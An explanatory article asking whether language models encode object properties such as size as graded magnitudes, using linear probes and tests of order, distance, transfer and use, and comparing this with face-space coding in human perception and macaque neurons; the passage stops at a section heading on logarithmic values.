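# Do language models represent object properties as magnitudes? The evidence and the comparison with face space

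## What it means for a language model to represent a magnitude

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. A magnitude is a property that comes in amounts, such as size, weight, age or temperature. Writers often mention magnitudes, mostly in loose terms. Researchers have asked whether a model trained only on text forms something like an internal scale, with a mouse low on it and an elephant high.

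Several kinds of stored information could lead a language model to answer correctly that an elephant is bigger than a dog, so the correct answer does not show that the model represents size as a magnitude. The model could store a list of comparisons that includes this one. It could store rough categories, so that "elephant" is linked to "big animal" and "dog" is not. Or it could store a size value for each animal and compare the two values.

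Psychologists faced the same problem when studying people. In 1973 Robert Moyer reported that people who compare the sizes of two named animals from memory answer faster the more the animals differ in size. Paivio (1975), in *Perceptual comparisons through the mind's eye*, set out the rival explanations: verbal habit (people often call elephants big), features such as "larger than the norm", a chain of stored relations in which a bear is larger than a wolf and a wolf larger than a duck, or an internal quantity that varies with size. Categories could explain some of these comparisons. Holyoak (1977), in *The Form of Analog Size Information in Memory*, pointed out that elephant and mouse would fall into different size categories, but wolf and dog would probably share one, so distinguishing their sizes requires a finer value. He also cites experiments with artificial materials in which decision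 time followed the absolute difference in size and not just the difference in rank, which favours a graded value.

Word association also affects how quickly people compare sizes. Holyoak, Dumais and Moyer (1979), in *Semantic association effects in a mental comparison task*, found that people took 1,512 milliseconds on average to compare dog with cat and 1,588 to compare goat with cat. Over 24 matched pairs, people were 112 milliseconds faster when the words were associated, although the size differences in those pairs were, if anything, smaller. A system that learns from which words occur together may well show the same effect.

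Early tests of language models left this ambiguity unresolved. *oLMpics* (2019) had models choose "larger" or "smaller" to complete a sentence about two objects. The errors of one model, RoBERTa-large, clustered among objects of similar size. Either a graded but imprecise size value or a set of coarse categories would produce that pattern, and telling them apart requires looking at the vectors inside the model.

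### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. What follows is, in outline, the account that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give of the usual design, the decoder-only transformer. Each token has a row in a large table of numbers, and the model starts from that row. A row of numbers like this is a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds two things to it:

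*new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output*

Attention gathers information from the vectors at the same and earlier positions in the text, while the feed-forward block works on one position at a time. The running total for one token at one layer is called its hidden state. After the last layer, the model converts the final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. In Meta's Llama 2 models, which Gurnee and Tegmark examined in *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), a hidden state has 4,096 to 8,192 entries, depending on the model's size.

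Older methods such as Word2Vec and GloVe produce static word vectors, one per word, so "elephant" has the same vector in "toy elephant" as in "wild elephant". A language model's hidden state at "elephant" can differ between the two phrases because attention can draw on the preceding word. Attention cannot draw on later words, so in "elephant-shaped eraser" the hidden state at "elephant" is unaffected by "eraser", and any correction has to come at a later token. The claim that a model represents the size of an elephant is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the token and the layer. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) go further in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, holding that such claims are well defined only for a particular model, location in it, definition of the feature and set of test items.

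### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

A hidden state with 4,096 entries is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Nobody can picture that many dimensions, but for most purposes we can picture a point in an ordinary room instead.

A direction is an arrow across the room. Projecting an animal's point onto the line of the arrow gives a single number, the point's position along that line. Moving the point at right angles to the arrow doesn't change the number. If size has a direction, the mouse is near the tail of the arrow, the elephant is near the tip, and the dog is somewhere between them.

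The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. The best-known example comes from word vectors, where adding a certain fixed vector to "king" gives a result near "queen". This pattern is less consistent than the example suggests. According to Lee and colleagues, GloVe vectors scored 75 per cent on one set of such analogies and less than 30 per cent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues trace the hypothesis's name to 1976, when it meant that people code numerical samples along an imaginary number line. In machine learning it has had less to do with amounts. Gurnee and Tegmark, who study places and dates, remark that nearly all the earlier evidence concerned features that are present or absent, or that fall into categories. If a direction represents a magnitude, a point's distance along it must also carry meaning.

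A subspace is a flat part of the space that may take more than one direction to span. Position on a map, for example, needs two directions, one for latitude and one for longitude. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) divides the space into a subspace for one concept and everything at right angles to it. An experimenter can then erase the concept by setting the vector's coordinates in that subspace to zero, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged.

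A manifold may curve, like a bent wire with animals threaded on it in order of size. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) gives the expected shapes, assuming that values and codes correspond continuously and one to one. A property with a low end and a high end gives an open curve, a cyclic property such as the time of year gives a loop, and a few separate values give separate points. The paper's examples are years, dates and colours. Object size would give an open curve.

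Representing size along a curve instead of a straight line lets later layers compute more from it. Those layers use a hidden state largely through weighted sums of its entries. If the hidden states for different sizes lie along a straight line, a weighted sum can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay flat as size increases, so it cannot peak at a medium-sized animal such as a dog. If they lie along an arch, with the mouse and the elephant at its feet and the dog at the top, horizontal position still gives size, and height gives "medium-sized". Modell and colleagues argue more generally that the richer the set of functions that weighted sums must compute from a value, the more dimensions the curve has to occupy.

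### Linear probes and R²

The standard tool for finding such structure is the probe. The basic idea, as Belinkov (2021) describes it in *Probing Classifiers*, is to train a second, simple model to predict a property from the first model's representations. For object size, an experimenter runs a few hundred object names through the language model, records the hidden state *h* at one layer (usually at the last token of the name), and looks up a reference size for each object. A linear probe predicts size as a weighted sum:

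*predicted size = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b*

The probe's weights define a direction in the space. Because there are thousands of weights and only a few hundred objects, the probe can usually reproduce any list of sizes exactly, even a random one. A good fit to those objects is therefore not evidence that the model represents size. Experimenters use ridge regression, which penalises large weights, and test the probe on objects they left out of the fit.

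The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the property that the predictions account for:

*R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)*

For example, Paivio had 49 students rate the size of objects from 1 (smallest) to 9 (largest), and the averages were 1.98 for a mouse, 4.06 for a dog and 8.35 for an elephant. A probe that predicts 3, 5 and 7 for these animals has an R² of 0.82. One that predicts 1, 2 and 3 also gets the order right, but its R² is −0.60, which is worse than guessing the mean of 4.80 every time. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for both probes because it depends only on order. Many studies report it beside R² for this reason.

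Zero is not always a fair baseline for R², because names can contain cues to the property being predicted. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) argues that published scores for places in New York City do not prove that a model has a map of the city, because cues in the wording of the names could produce similar scores.

### Four tests

An internal code deserves the name magnitude-like if it meets these conditions:

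- Order: a probe can read a value from the hidden state for a single object, and the values put new objects in the right order.
- Distance: the more two objects differ in the property, the further apart their codes lie.
- Transfer: one code serves many kinds of object, so that what a probe picks up from animals also works for furniture and vehicles.
- Use: changing the code changes the model's answers in the way the new value predicts.

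Recovering the correct order of sizes is too weak a test of whether a model represents size as a magnitude. Suppose a model has no size value for a mouse, a dog and an elephant, only three yes-or-no features for "small", "medium" and "large", each with its own direction at right angles to the others. A probe that gives these features weights of 1.98, 4.06 and 8.35 will still read out all three sizes perfectly. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this worry about their own maps. If a model only marks which country a place is in, a probe can assign each country its latitude and appear to have found a graded map, even though the geometry came from the labels used to fit the probe.

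Testing more objects helps distinguish a magnitude from a few size categories. Paivio's students rated a wolf's size at 4.86, higher than a dog's, but a model with only three categories cannot rank the wolf above the dog. This failure may barely lower R², because most of the variation in size is between categories.

The distances between animals reveal a categorical code more directly. Three features of equal strength at right angles put every pair of animals equally far apart, at √2 times the length of one feature. On Paivio's scale, the gap between dog and elephant is 4.29 and the gap between mouse and dog is 2.08, so a code graded by those ratings would put the elephant about twice as far from the dog as the mouse is. This prediction depends on the scale. The larger gap is between mouse and dog if gaps are measured as ratios of body weight, since a dog weighs roughly a thousand times as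 much as a mouse and an elephant only a few hundred times as much as a dog. On a curved manifold, the distances also depend on whether they are measured in a straight line or along the manifold.

A transfer test helps show whether a probe has found a single scale or combined several. A model might have one direction for the size of animals and an unrelated one for the size of vehicles, and a probe fitted to both groups could add the two directions together and appear to have found a single scale. To check for this, researchers can fit the probe on animals alone and test it on other things. Paivio's list includes non-animal counterparts, such as a tomato (1.94), a tricycle (4.06) and a bus (8.35). Gurnee and Tegmark ran a similar test on places and dates by holding out whole classes of entity. Transfer can also be partial, with the probe putting the new items in the right order but getting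 every value wrong by the same amount.

A stored list of comparisons has the most difficulty covering a large set of objects. Paivio's ratings cover 176 items, which make 15,400 pairs. A graded code needs 176 values to cover all the pairs, whereas a list needs an entry for each pair or some way of chaining entries together. Many of those entries would probably be missing from written text, since few authors are likely to have written that a mouse is smaller than a tricycle.

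A model may not use a code even if the code passes the tests of order, distance and transfer, because a probe shows only that information is present. To test use, experimenters change part of a hidden state, for instance by copying in the corresponding part from another input (activation patching), and observe the output. The model may use only a simpler part of the code's shape. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) reports a model whose codes for numerals lie on a curve but which relies on a single direction when it compares two numerals.

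| Test | List of comparisons | Size categories | Graded size value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Order emerges only from counting how many things each animal exceeds | Mouse, dog and elephant in order; dog and wolf tie | All in order, with the wolf above the dog |
| Distance | Ranks at most, with the dog midway | All three equally far apart, if each category has its own direction | Gaps follow the differences in size |
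| Transfer | No answer where the list has no entry, as for mouse and tricycle | Works only if animals and vehicles share the same categories | A probe fitted on animals puts the tricycle near the dog and the bus near the elephant |
| Use | Editing one entry changes one comparison | The dog's comparisons change in a jump, when its category changes | Raising the dog's value moves it past the wolf, then the horse, then the elephant |

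A real model may not fit a single column. Holyoak considered the possibility that people use categories for easy comparisons and a finer value for close ones, and a network could do the same. The distinction between the last two columns can also be unclear, because sufficiently narrow categories that lie in order along one direction amount to a graded value with limited resolution. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their checks do not fully exclude a hierarchy of yes-or-no features.

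### Why face space is the comparison

Psychologists have long modelled perception with spaces in which similar things lie close together. *Spaces in the Brain* (Balkenius and Gärdenfors, 2016) reviews several, including human colour space, whose three dimensions are hue, saturation and brightness. Face space treats each face as a point in a continuous space whose dimensions are the ways faces vary. It is a useful comparison because researchers have studied it in neurons as well as in people's judgements, and because large populations of neurons can jointly code a few dimensions, much as thousands of entries in a hidden state might jointly code size. The match is imperfect because an object can differ from the average size only by being bigger or smaller, whereas a face can differ from the average face along many dimensions. A size code could therefore correspond to at most one axis of face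 space. The counterpart of face space as a whole would be a space of objects in which size is one dimension among several.

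## Face space: how human vision is thought to code faces

The psychologist Tim Valentine proposed face space in 1991 to explain how people remember and recognise faces. Its dimensions might include the width of the face or the distance between the eyes, but Valentine did not give a fixed list. Most of the theory's predictions come from how the points that represent faces are distributed. Most faces are close to average on any one dimension, so the points cluster around the average face and thin out further away.

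On this account, a person recognises a face by matching it to the nearest stored point, and the match is never exact. Near the centre of the space, where faces are crowded together, a small error can lead to the wrong face. Further out, the same error rarely does because there are few close neighbours, which is why people recognise distinctive faces more reliably than typical ones. Turning a face upside down or showing it only briefly makes the errors larger.

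Caricatures make a face more distinctive. Dakin and Omigie (2009), in *Psychophysical evidence for a non-linear representation of facial identity*, give a formula for producing them, in which *W* is the identity strength of the new picture:

*new face = average face + W × (original face − average face)*

An identity strength of 1 gives the original face, and 0 gives the average face. At 1.5, every difference from the average is 50% larger, which produces a caricature. A negative value gives an anti-face on the opposite side of the average, so a wide face with close-set eyes becomes a narrow face with wide-set eyes. If the average is at (0, 0) and a face is at (2, 1), its caricature is at (3, 1.5) and its anti-face is at (−2, −1). The caricature is in an emptier region than the original, and people do identify caricatures faster and more accurately than undistorted faces.

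Face space also offers an explanation of the other-race effect, the difficulty people have in telling apart the faces of ethnic groups they rarely meet. These faces lie far from the average of the faces the viewer knows, but close to one another, because the viewer's dimensions are suited to the differences among familiar faces. Viewers confuse them because they are so close together. Distance from the average therefore makes a face easier to recognise only if the face is also farther from its neighbours.

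### Norm-based and exemplar-based coding

The theory has two versions. In one, norm-based coding, the visual system codes a face by its direction and distance from the average face, or norm. The direction carries the face's identity, and the distance carries its distinctiveness. If the norm is at (0, 0), a face at (3, 4) is 5 units away, and its caricature at (4.5, 6) is 7.5 units away in the same direction.

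In exemplar-based coding, the visual system codes a face by its similarity to stored faces. The average face matters only because many stored faces lie near it. Exemplar-based and norm-based coding both explain why distinctive faces and caricatures are easy to recognise, so those findings are not evidence for one over the other.

Norm-based and exemplar-based coding make different predictions about neurons. If neurons encode how a face departs from a norm, they should fire least for faces near the average and more for faces farther from it. A neuron tuned to an exemplar should fire most for one particular face and less for faces that differ from it in any direction.

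### Staring at an anti-face

Researchers used adaptation to test the theory in people. Looking at green for a few seconds makes a white screen look reddish, and looking at a tall ellipse makes a circle look wider. These aftereffects shift perception away from what the person has just seen.

In 2001 a team led from the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen looked for an aftereffect of facial identity. They computed an average face from scans of 200 heads and taught participants to name four individuals. The participants then saw versions of these faces weakened towards the average, for 200 milliseconds each, and chose which of the four each one was. They needed an identity strength of about 0.11 to recognise a face. At zero strength all four faces are the average face, and participants were right 25 per cent of the time, as expected by chance.

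The participants then repeated the task, but looked at an anti-face of strength −0.8 for five seconds before each test. When the anti-face and the test face belonged to the same individual, the recognition threshold fell by 0.125, to slightly on the anti-face's side of the average. Participants now matched the average face, which has no identity of its own, to the individual opposite the anti-face on more than 60 per cent of trials. Adaptation made recognition worse when the test face was a weak version of one of the other three people.

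Practice did not create the aftereffect, since eight new participants with less than an hour's exposure to the faces gave the average face the opposite identity on 45 per cent of trials. According to *Face Adaptation Effects*, a review of this research, several later studies replicated the aftereffect.

Simpler kinds of adaptation can also change how a face looks. *On the hierarchical inheritance of aftereffects in the visual system* reports that looking at a happy face makes a neutral one look sad, and that adaptation to the tilt of the lines in the mouth accounts for the whole effect. The Tübingen team guarded against this by having participants move their eyes between the anti-face and the test face, so that the two fell on different parts of the retina. The aftereffect was almost as large after a shift of 6 degrees, which makes adaptation to local lines and edges an unlikely explanation.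 Inverting both faces didn't weaken the aftereffect, although it made the faces harder to recognize.

Two further findings support a special role for the average. *Adaptation aftereffects reveal how categorization training changes the encoding of face identity* cites studies in which more extreme anti-faces produced larger aftereffects. It also cites a comparison between pairs of equally dissimilar faces, where the aftereffect was stronger if the line between the two faces passed through the average.

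### The reply from exemplar models

Researchers who favour exemplar-based coding have replied that their models predict aftereffects too. The models can use a mechanism that *Visual adaptation and face perception* describes for vision in general. Seeing something weakens the responses of the neurons that respond to it, which biases the pattern of responses to whatever comes next.

Suppose three neurons are tuned to positions −1, 0 and +1 on the line from an anti-face to its original, and the average face makes them fire at rates of 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The perceived position is the mean of the neurons' positions, weighted by their firing rates, which here is 0. If staring at the anti-face halves the first neuron's response, the rates become 0.25, 1 and 0.5, and the perceived position moves to +0.14. The average face now looks slightly like the original, even though the average has no special status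 in the model.

An aftereffect is therefore consistent with both theories, but their predictions differ for very extreme anti-faces. In a norm-based model, the aftereffect should keep growing as the anti-face becomes more extreme, whereas in an exemplar model it should eventually shrink, because a very distant anti-face barely affects the neurons that respond to faces near the average. The larger aftereffects from more extreme anti-faces favour norm-based coding, but not decisively, because exemplar neurons with broad tuning could also produce a growing effect over the range in which the pictures still look like faces.

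The two accounts also differ on faces more extreme than the one the viewer adapts to. If adaptation moves the norm towards the adapting face, all faces should appear to shift in the same direction. If it weakens neurons tuned near the adapting face, faces on both sides of that face should appear to move away from it. Storrs and Arnold took the second view in *Face aftereffects involve local repulsion, not renormalization* (2015).

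Adapting to the average face should have no effect if adaptation works by moving the norm towards the adapting face, because the norm is already there. Repulsion from the average, however, would make weak versions of a face look more distinctive. The Tübingen team tested adaptation to the average face as a control and found that thresholds fell by 0.024, compared with 0.11 for anti-faces, which is a small change in the direction repulsion predicts. *Face identity and facial expression representations with adaptation paradigms* describes earlier experiments with stretched and compressed faces, in which adapting to an undistorted face had no effect.

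### Is identity coded in equal steps?

Because recognition scores in the 2001 study rose so smoothly with identity strength, the Tübingen team concluded that equal steps in the morphing were equal steps in perceived identity. Dakin and Omigie tested this more directly. They showed observers three faces for half a second and asked which was the odd one out. Two of the faces were identical, and the third had extra identity strength. They repeated the task with the identical pair at strengths from 0 to 1.25.

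If perceived identity rose in equal steps, the smallest detectable difference would be the same everywhere. Observers were in fact best at detecting differences at intermediate strengths, and worse both near the average and near the full face. To explain this, Dakin and Omigie fitted a curve relating the strength of the internal response, *R*, to identity strength, *x*:

*R = R_max × xⁿ / (bⁿ + xⁿ)*

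*R_max* sets the height of the curve, and *b* is the strength at which the response reaches half that height. When *n* is 1, the curve is steepest at the average face and flattens from there. When *n* is greater than 1, the curve starts flat, steepens and then flattens again, so small differences are easiest to see some distance from the average face. Their estimates of *n* were mostly between 1.1 and 1.5, which is a modest departure from the curve where *n* is 1.

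The study had only four observers, including Dakin and Omigie themselves, and the dip in the threshold was statistically significant in 8 of 12 cases. They also tried to line up the curves for different faces by rescaling each one by how easily observers could tell that face from the average. The curves still lined up poorly, which they took as a reason to doubt that the average is the natural origin for such judgements. Identity strength is still ordered and graded in these results, but its perceived spacing is uneven.

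### Single neurons and brain scans

The adaptation and discrimination experiments measured human behaviour, so researchers can only infer the underlying code from them. In 2006 members of the Tübingen team reported recordings from single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of macaques, a region of the temporal lobe that processes complex shapes. The monkeys saw human faces at nine identity strengths, from the average to a caricature at 1.6. The neurons' tuning was most often centred on the average face, and their firing increased almost linearly with identity strength. Giese and Leopold (2005) had compared computer models of both codes with macaque recordings and found that the norm-based model fitted better.

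Functional MRI (fMRI) can be used in people, but it measures changes in blood oxygen and so pools the activity of many neurons. Dakin and Omigie describe an fMRI study of the fusiform face area, a part of the human temporal lobe that responds strongly to faces. The area's signal grew as faces moved away from the average along an identity trajectory, the line through the average and one individual's face. Changes at right angles to that line did not produce a comparable increase. This pattern may not be specific to faces. In *Dynamic norm-based encoding for unfamiliar shapes in human visual cortex*, shapes close to the average of their class produced a smaller response than other shapes in the class.

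Carlin and Kriegeskorte (2017), in *Adjudicating between face-coding models with individual-face fMRI responses*, compared several face-coding models in the same ten people. They generated 12 faces for each participant, at three distances from the average face in each of four directions, and showed each face from two viewpoints. They used representational similarity analysis, which compares the measured distances between brain responses with the distances each model predicts.

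Distances in the computer-generated face space had a correlation of 0.83 with participants' similarity judgements, but only 0.17 with responses in the fusiform face area. One reason for the lower correlation was that moving a face away from the average changed the brain's response much more than moving it an equal distance sideways. A ramp model, whose neurons fire more the further a face lies in one direction, explained the fusiform responses better than a model whose neurons are tuned to particular faces. But a model that did not use face space, and only filtered the images for stripes of different widths and orientations, did about as well as the ramp model.

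The ramp model succeeded only when Carlin and Kriegeskorte accounted for how fMRI averages the activity of many neurons. Suppose one neuron fires in proportion to how far a face lies to the right of the average face, another in proportion to how far it lies to the left, and neither can fire below zero. Their mean response is lowest at the average face and rises on both sides, even though each neuron's response rises on only one side. A scan that appears to show norm-based coding may therefore come from neurons that each code a single direction.

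### The axis code

The most detailed evidence for ramps comes from macaques. *The code for facial identity in the primate brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) reported that each recorded neuron measures a face's position along one axis of face space. The neurons were in face patches, areas of the inferotemporal cortex where most neurons respond more to faces than to other things.

To build the space, they marked 58 landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth, on each of 200 photographs of human faces. The positions of the landmarks gave the shape of each face. They then warped every photograph so that its landmarks matched the average positions, which left only appearance, such as skin tone and texture. Principal components analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 features each. Each face became a list of 50 numbers, from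 which a computer could draw it.

Chang and Tsao generated 2,000 new faces at random and showed them to two monkeys while recording from 205 neurons. Firing rose steadily along one direction for each neuron. In the notation of She, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex*, the response is

*r = c·f + c₀*

where *f* is the list of features of the face, *c* is a list of weights that sets the direction of the neuron's axis, and *c₀* is a constant. The dot stands for a weighted sum, as in a linear probe.

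If faces are described by only two features, a neuron might have *c* = (2, 0) and *c₀* = 5. Its response to a face at (1, 3) is 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 + 5 = 7, and its response to a face at (1, −3) is also 7. The responses are equal because the faces differ only in a direction at right angles to the neuron's axis, even though they may look very different. An exemplar neuron tuned to the face at (1, 3) would respond strongly to that face and much less to the other, which is 6 units away.

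A second neuron with *c* = (0, 1) and the same constant responds differently to the two faces, giving 8 for the first and 2 for the second. We can now recover the first face from its two responses, 7 and 8, because its first feature is (7 − 5) / 2 = 1 and its second is 8 − 5 = 3. Both responses are needed to find the face's exact position. Real neurons are noisy, so a decoder does better with many of them.

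Chang and Tsao tested this by fitting a linear decoder to the responses to 1,999 faces and using it to predict the 50 features of the remaining face. They counted a face as correctly identified when the predicted features were closer to its true features than to those of any other face in a group. With groups of 40 faces, the decoder was right about 75 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent by chance. Drawings made from the predicted features closely resembled the faces the monkeys had seen. Neurons in the middle face patches carried more information about shape, while those in AM, a patch further forward, carried more about appearance.

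A population of exemplar neurons can also carry enough information to identify a face, so good decoding alone would not show that the neurons use axes. Responses along directions at right angles to each axis are stronger evidence. Exemplar neurons with matching noise gave bell-shaped curves along those directions, whereas the recorded neurons gave almost flat ones. This was true even of AM neurons that fired for only a few faces and that researchers had previously taken for detectors of particular individuals.

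Chang and Tsao also compared how well the two models predicted responses to faces left out of the fit. In 32 neurons, the axis model explained 57 per cent of the variance on average and the exemplar model 42 per cent. No model could have explained more than about 72 per cent, because the neurons responded differently to repeated showings of the same picture. Chang and Tsao passed both models' predictions through a flexible curve before comparing them with the recordings, so these figures allow for some curvature, and the formula with its straight ramp is an approximation.

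The researchers also found a neuron's axis during a recording session and immediately generated faces that differed only in directions at right angles to that axis. The neuron responded almost identically to all of them. This is stronger evidence than a better fit to existing data because it tested a prediction about a specific neuron on new pictures.

An axis code does not need a norm. If we measure features from the point (1, 0) instead of from the average face, the first neuron's constant changes from 5 to 7, but its weights and its response to every face stay the same. A purely linear neuron's response continues through the average as it would through any other point. This makes the axis code hard to reconcile with the 2006 recordings, in which firing tended to rise in different directions away from the average. Although both axis and norm-based codes depend on direction, evidence for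 an axis code does not show that the average face has a special role.

In a commentary on the macaque study, Rossion and Taubert (2017) rejected the widely reported claim that the study had worked out the code for recognising individuals. They pointed out that researchers had long proposed population codes for faces, and called the rival idea of one neuron per face a straw man.

Besides the axis code, some parts of the brain show exemplar-like responses. Recordings from the human medial temporal lobe, which is involved in long-term memory, have found neurons that fire for one person across very different pictures, and in some cases for the person's written name. *Simple and complex cells revisited* suggests that the brain converts an axis code in the inferotemporal cortex into these more abstract responses. The recordings of the two kinds of response come from different species and regions,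 so they don't show the conversion happening in one brain.

### How many dimensions?

The number of dimensions in these studies depends heavily on the pictures. Chang and Tsao's space had 50 because they kept 25 shape features and 25 appearance features. When they examined the axes of AM neurons that mainly coded appearance, they found 47 statistically significant dimensions. Since the maximum was 50, the neurons covered most of the space the experimenters had built, but we can't tell from this result how many dimensions they would cover if the pictures varied in more ways.

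Each neuron responded to far fewer features, 6.1 of the 50 on average and never more than 17. A study by She and colleagues described monkey faces with 120 parameters, but that number is again a property of the pictures. None of these figures is an estimate for human vision. Carlin and Kriegeskorte tested humans, but showed them faces from two-dimensional slices of a larger space, so their study could not measure the total number of dimensions.

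"Few dimensions" therefore means roughly 50 or 100, which is few compared with the number of faces they can describe. With ten distinguishable steps on each dimension, 50 dimensions could describe 10⁵⁰ faces.

### A code that changes within a fraction of a second

The axis code formula treats *c* as fixed, but two later macaque studies found that it varies. Liang She and colleagues asked whether a neuron uses the same axis for familiar and unfamiliar faces. They showed monkeys pictures and videos of monkey faces every day for at least a month, until the monkeys had 36 familiar faces. They then recorded from three face patches while showing the monkeys these faces mixed with 1,000 unfamiliar ones.

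At first the neurons coded familiar and unfamiliar faces along nearly the same axis. After about 105 milliseconds in AM, and somewhat later in a patch in the perirhinal cortex, the axis for familiar faces rotated away from the axis for unfamiliar ones. The rotation was much weaker in a third patch at the tip of the temporal lobe. A general weakening of the response to familiar faces could not explain the change, because the order of the responses also changed. After the rotation, faces from the middle of the original ramp often produced the strongest firing.

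Suppose the neuron with *c* = (2, 0) rotates to *c* = (1.2, 1.6). The faces at (1, 3) and (1, −3), which both gave 7, now give 11 and 1.4. A decoder based on the old axis would convert 11 to a first feature of 3, when the true value is 1. She and colleagues found this kind of failure in the recordings, where a decoder fitted to unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces well from early responses but poorly from late ones.

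In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026) found a change that does not depend on familiarity. They showed three macaques 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, and described each picture with 60 dimensions taken from AlexNet, a neural network trained to recognise objects. For each neuron, they worked out one axis from the responses to faces and another from the responses to objects.

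For about the first 100 milliseconds, the two axes were aligned, and both pointed towards the region of the space where faces lie. A neuron with such an axis fires more for more face-like pictures, which is useful for detecting faces. Then the face axis reversed along the two main dimensions of the space, while the object axis stayed the same. The reversal was clear in 62 per cent of neurons in a middle face patch and 57 per cent in AM. In the two-feature example, *c* would go from (2, 0) to (−2, 0), and the response to the face at (1, 3) would fall from 7 to 3.

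The neurons switched together in less than 20 milliseconds and, at the same time, began to respond to finer features that distinguish one face from another. These late responses improved the reconstruction of individual faces. Shi and colleagues conclude that the neurons first detect a face with a code that applies to all objects and then identify it with a code specific to faces.

Both results limit what the 2017 study can establish. Chang and Tsao's decoder used firing summed from 50 to 300 milliseconds after each picture appeared, a window that includes the switch, so the axis they measured for each neuron may blend an early axis with a later one. A neuron's response at any moment can still be close to linear, but its weights depend on the time since the picture appeared and on what the monkey is looking at.

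### Five signatures of face-space coding

These experiments suggest five properties to look for in any system that might code things as the visual system codes faces. The properties can occur separately, so finding one in a language model would not establish the others. For example, an axis code can lack a special centre, and an exemplar code can produce aftereffects.

| Signature | What would show it | Where the evidence comes from |
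|---|---|---|
| A meaningful centre | The code treats the average differently from other points, for example with a minimum response there | Macaque neurons, human fMRI and human aftereffects, though exemplar models can explain some of these |
| Distance as distinctiveness | Items further from the average are more distinctive and easier to identify | Human behaviour and fMRI, with crowded clusters such as other-race faces as an exception |
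| Linear axes with flat orthogonal directions | A unit's response rises steadily along one direction and does not change at right angles to it | Macaque neurons, with axes that can change after about 100 milliseconds |
| Few dimensions | A short list of features is enough to reconstruct an item and tell it from others | Macaque neurons, using spaces of 50 or more dimensions that the experimenters built |
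| Aftereffects | Exposure to one item shifts the perception of the next one away from it, most strongly along the line through the average | Human behaviour |

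## Choosing the property, the objects and the reference values

Before fitting a probe, an experimenter has to choose a property, a set of objects and a reference value for each object, which is treated as correct. Poor choices can make a language model appear to represent a magnitude when it doesn't, or hide one that it does represent.

### One number or several

Weight, speed and temperature each need only one number, but size could mean height, length or volume, and these can rank objects differently. A floor lamp is taller than a washing machine but has much less volume. Konkle and Oliva (2011), in *Canonical Visual Size for Real-World Objects*, measured size as the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses the object, ignoring its depth.

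Colour and shape need several numbers. Hue is also cyclic, so a probe that treats it as an ordinary quantity from 0 to 360 degrees puts two nearly identical reds at opposite ends. Shape has no agreed list of dimensions. Researchers sometimes reduce it to one number, as Huang, Song and Liu (2022) did in *Real-world size of objects serves as an axis of object space*, using an object's perimeter *P* and area *A*:

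*aspect ratio = P² / (4πA)*

The ratio is 1 for a circle, 1.27 for a square and 3.85 for a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide. Many different shapes share the same ratio, so a probe that predicts it well would show that the model represents how compact or spiky things are, but would show little about whether it represents other aspects of their shape.

### Where the reference values come from

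Physical measurements are the obvious source of reference values, but they describe individual objects, and a probe usually needs one value for a whole kind. Adult dogs range from about 2 kg to more than 80 kg, so any single weight for "dog" is a convention. A language model also learns from what people write, so if people commonly misjudge the size of something, the model may reproduce their mistake. A comparison with measurements would show this as an error even if the model had an excellent internal scale.

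Human ratings come closer to what people believe. *Principles of coarse-scale functional organization in occipitotemporal cortex* (Stoinski, Konkle and Hebart, 2026) describes size ratings for 1,854 kinds of object. Participants read an object's name and marked its size on a slider with 520 steps. Nine reference objects, from a grain of sand to an aircraft carrier, showed what the positions meant. The slider then zoomed in, and participants marked the smallest and largest sizes the object could have. This range is useful for something like a boat, which has no typical size.

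Ratings are useful only if the questions make sense. In *How Large Are Lions?*, Elazar, Mahabal and colleagues (2019) examined comparisons labelled by crowd workers and found questions such as whether a father is bigger than clothes and whether a friend is stronger than a bed. They had newly trained raters judge 7,322 of the comparisons again, and discarded 59.5 per cent because the objects were not comparable or the raters disagreed.

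Elazar and colleagues also built the main resource of the third kind, Distributions over Quantities, which takes its values from billions of English web pages. A program finds numbers with units, such as "50 miles per hour", converts them to standard units and assigns them to the nouns, verbs and adjectives nearby. It skips sentences that contain words such as "not". The values assigned to each word form a distribution, and the median can serve as the word's reference value. The collection has more than 350,000 entries with over 1,000 observations each, far more than people could measure or rate by hand.

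Comparing medians gave the right answer for up to 87.7 per cent of 486 pairs drawn from 41 physical objects. On a new set that mostly compared things of the same category, it was right only 62 per cent of the time, and always giving the most common answer scored 50 per cent. Many of the errors arise because the program treats a number near a word as a measurement of the thing named. From the phrase "Everest from nine miles away", it records nine miles as a length for Everest. Alfalfa appears to weigh tons because people write about harvests rather than single plants. The lengths found for "bat" probably mix those of the animal and the sports equipment with the distances that bats fly. People also write more about extremes, and the average temperature for Turkey came out at 58.8 °C.

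Different groups of people may also judge the mined values differently. Elazar and colleagues widened each median to a range and asked raters whether the range was typical. Raters in India accepted 58 per cent of the price ranges, compared with 76 per cent for raters in the United States. The Indian raters said a suit could not cost between $1,000 and $10,000, while all the American raters said it could.

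Mined values are a particular problem when testing language models, because the models learned from similar text and may have picked up the same errors. A model that places alfalfa among things weighing tons would score well against mined values but badly against measurements. Agreement with mined values could therefore mean only that the model tracks which numbers appear near which words. Experimenters can guard against this by also scoring the probe against measurements or ratings, and by examining the objects on which the sources disagree.

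### Raw or logarithmic values

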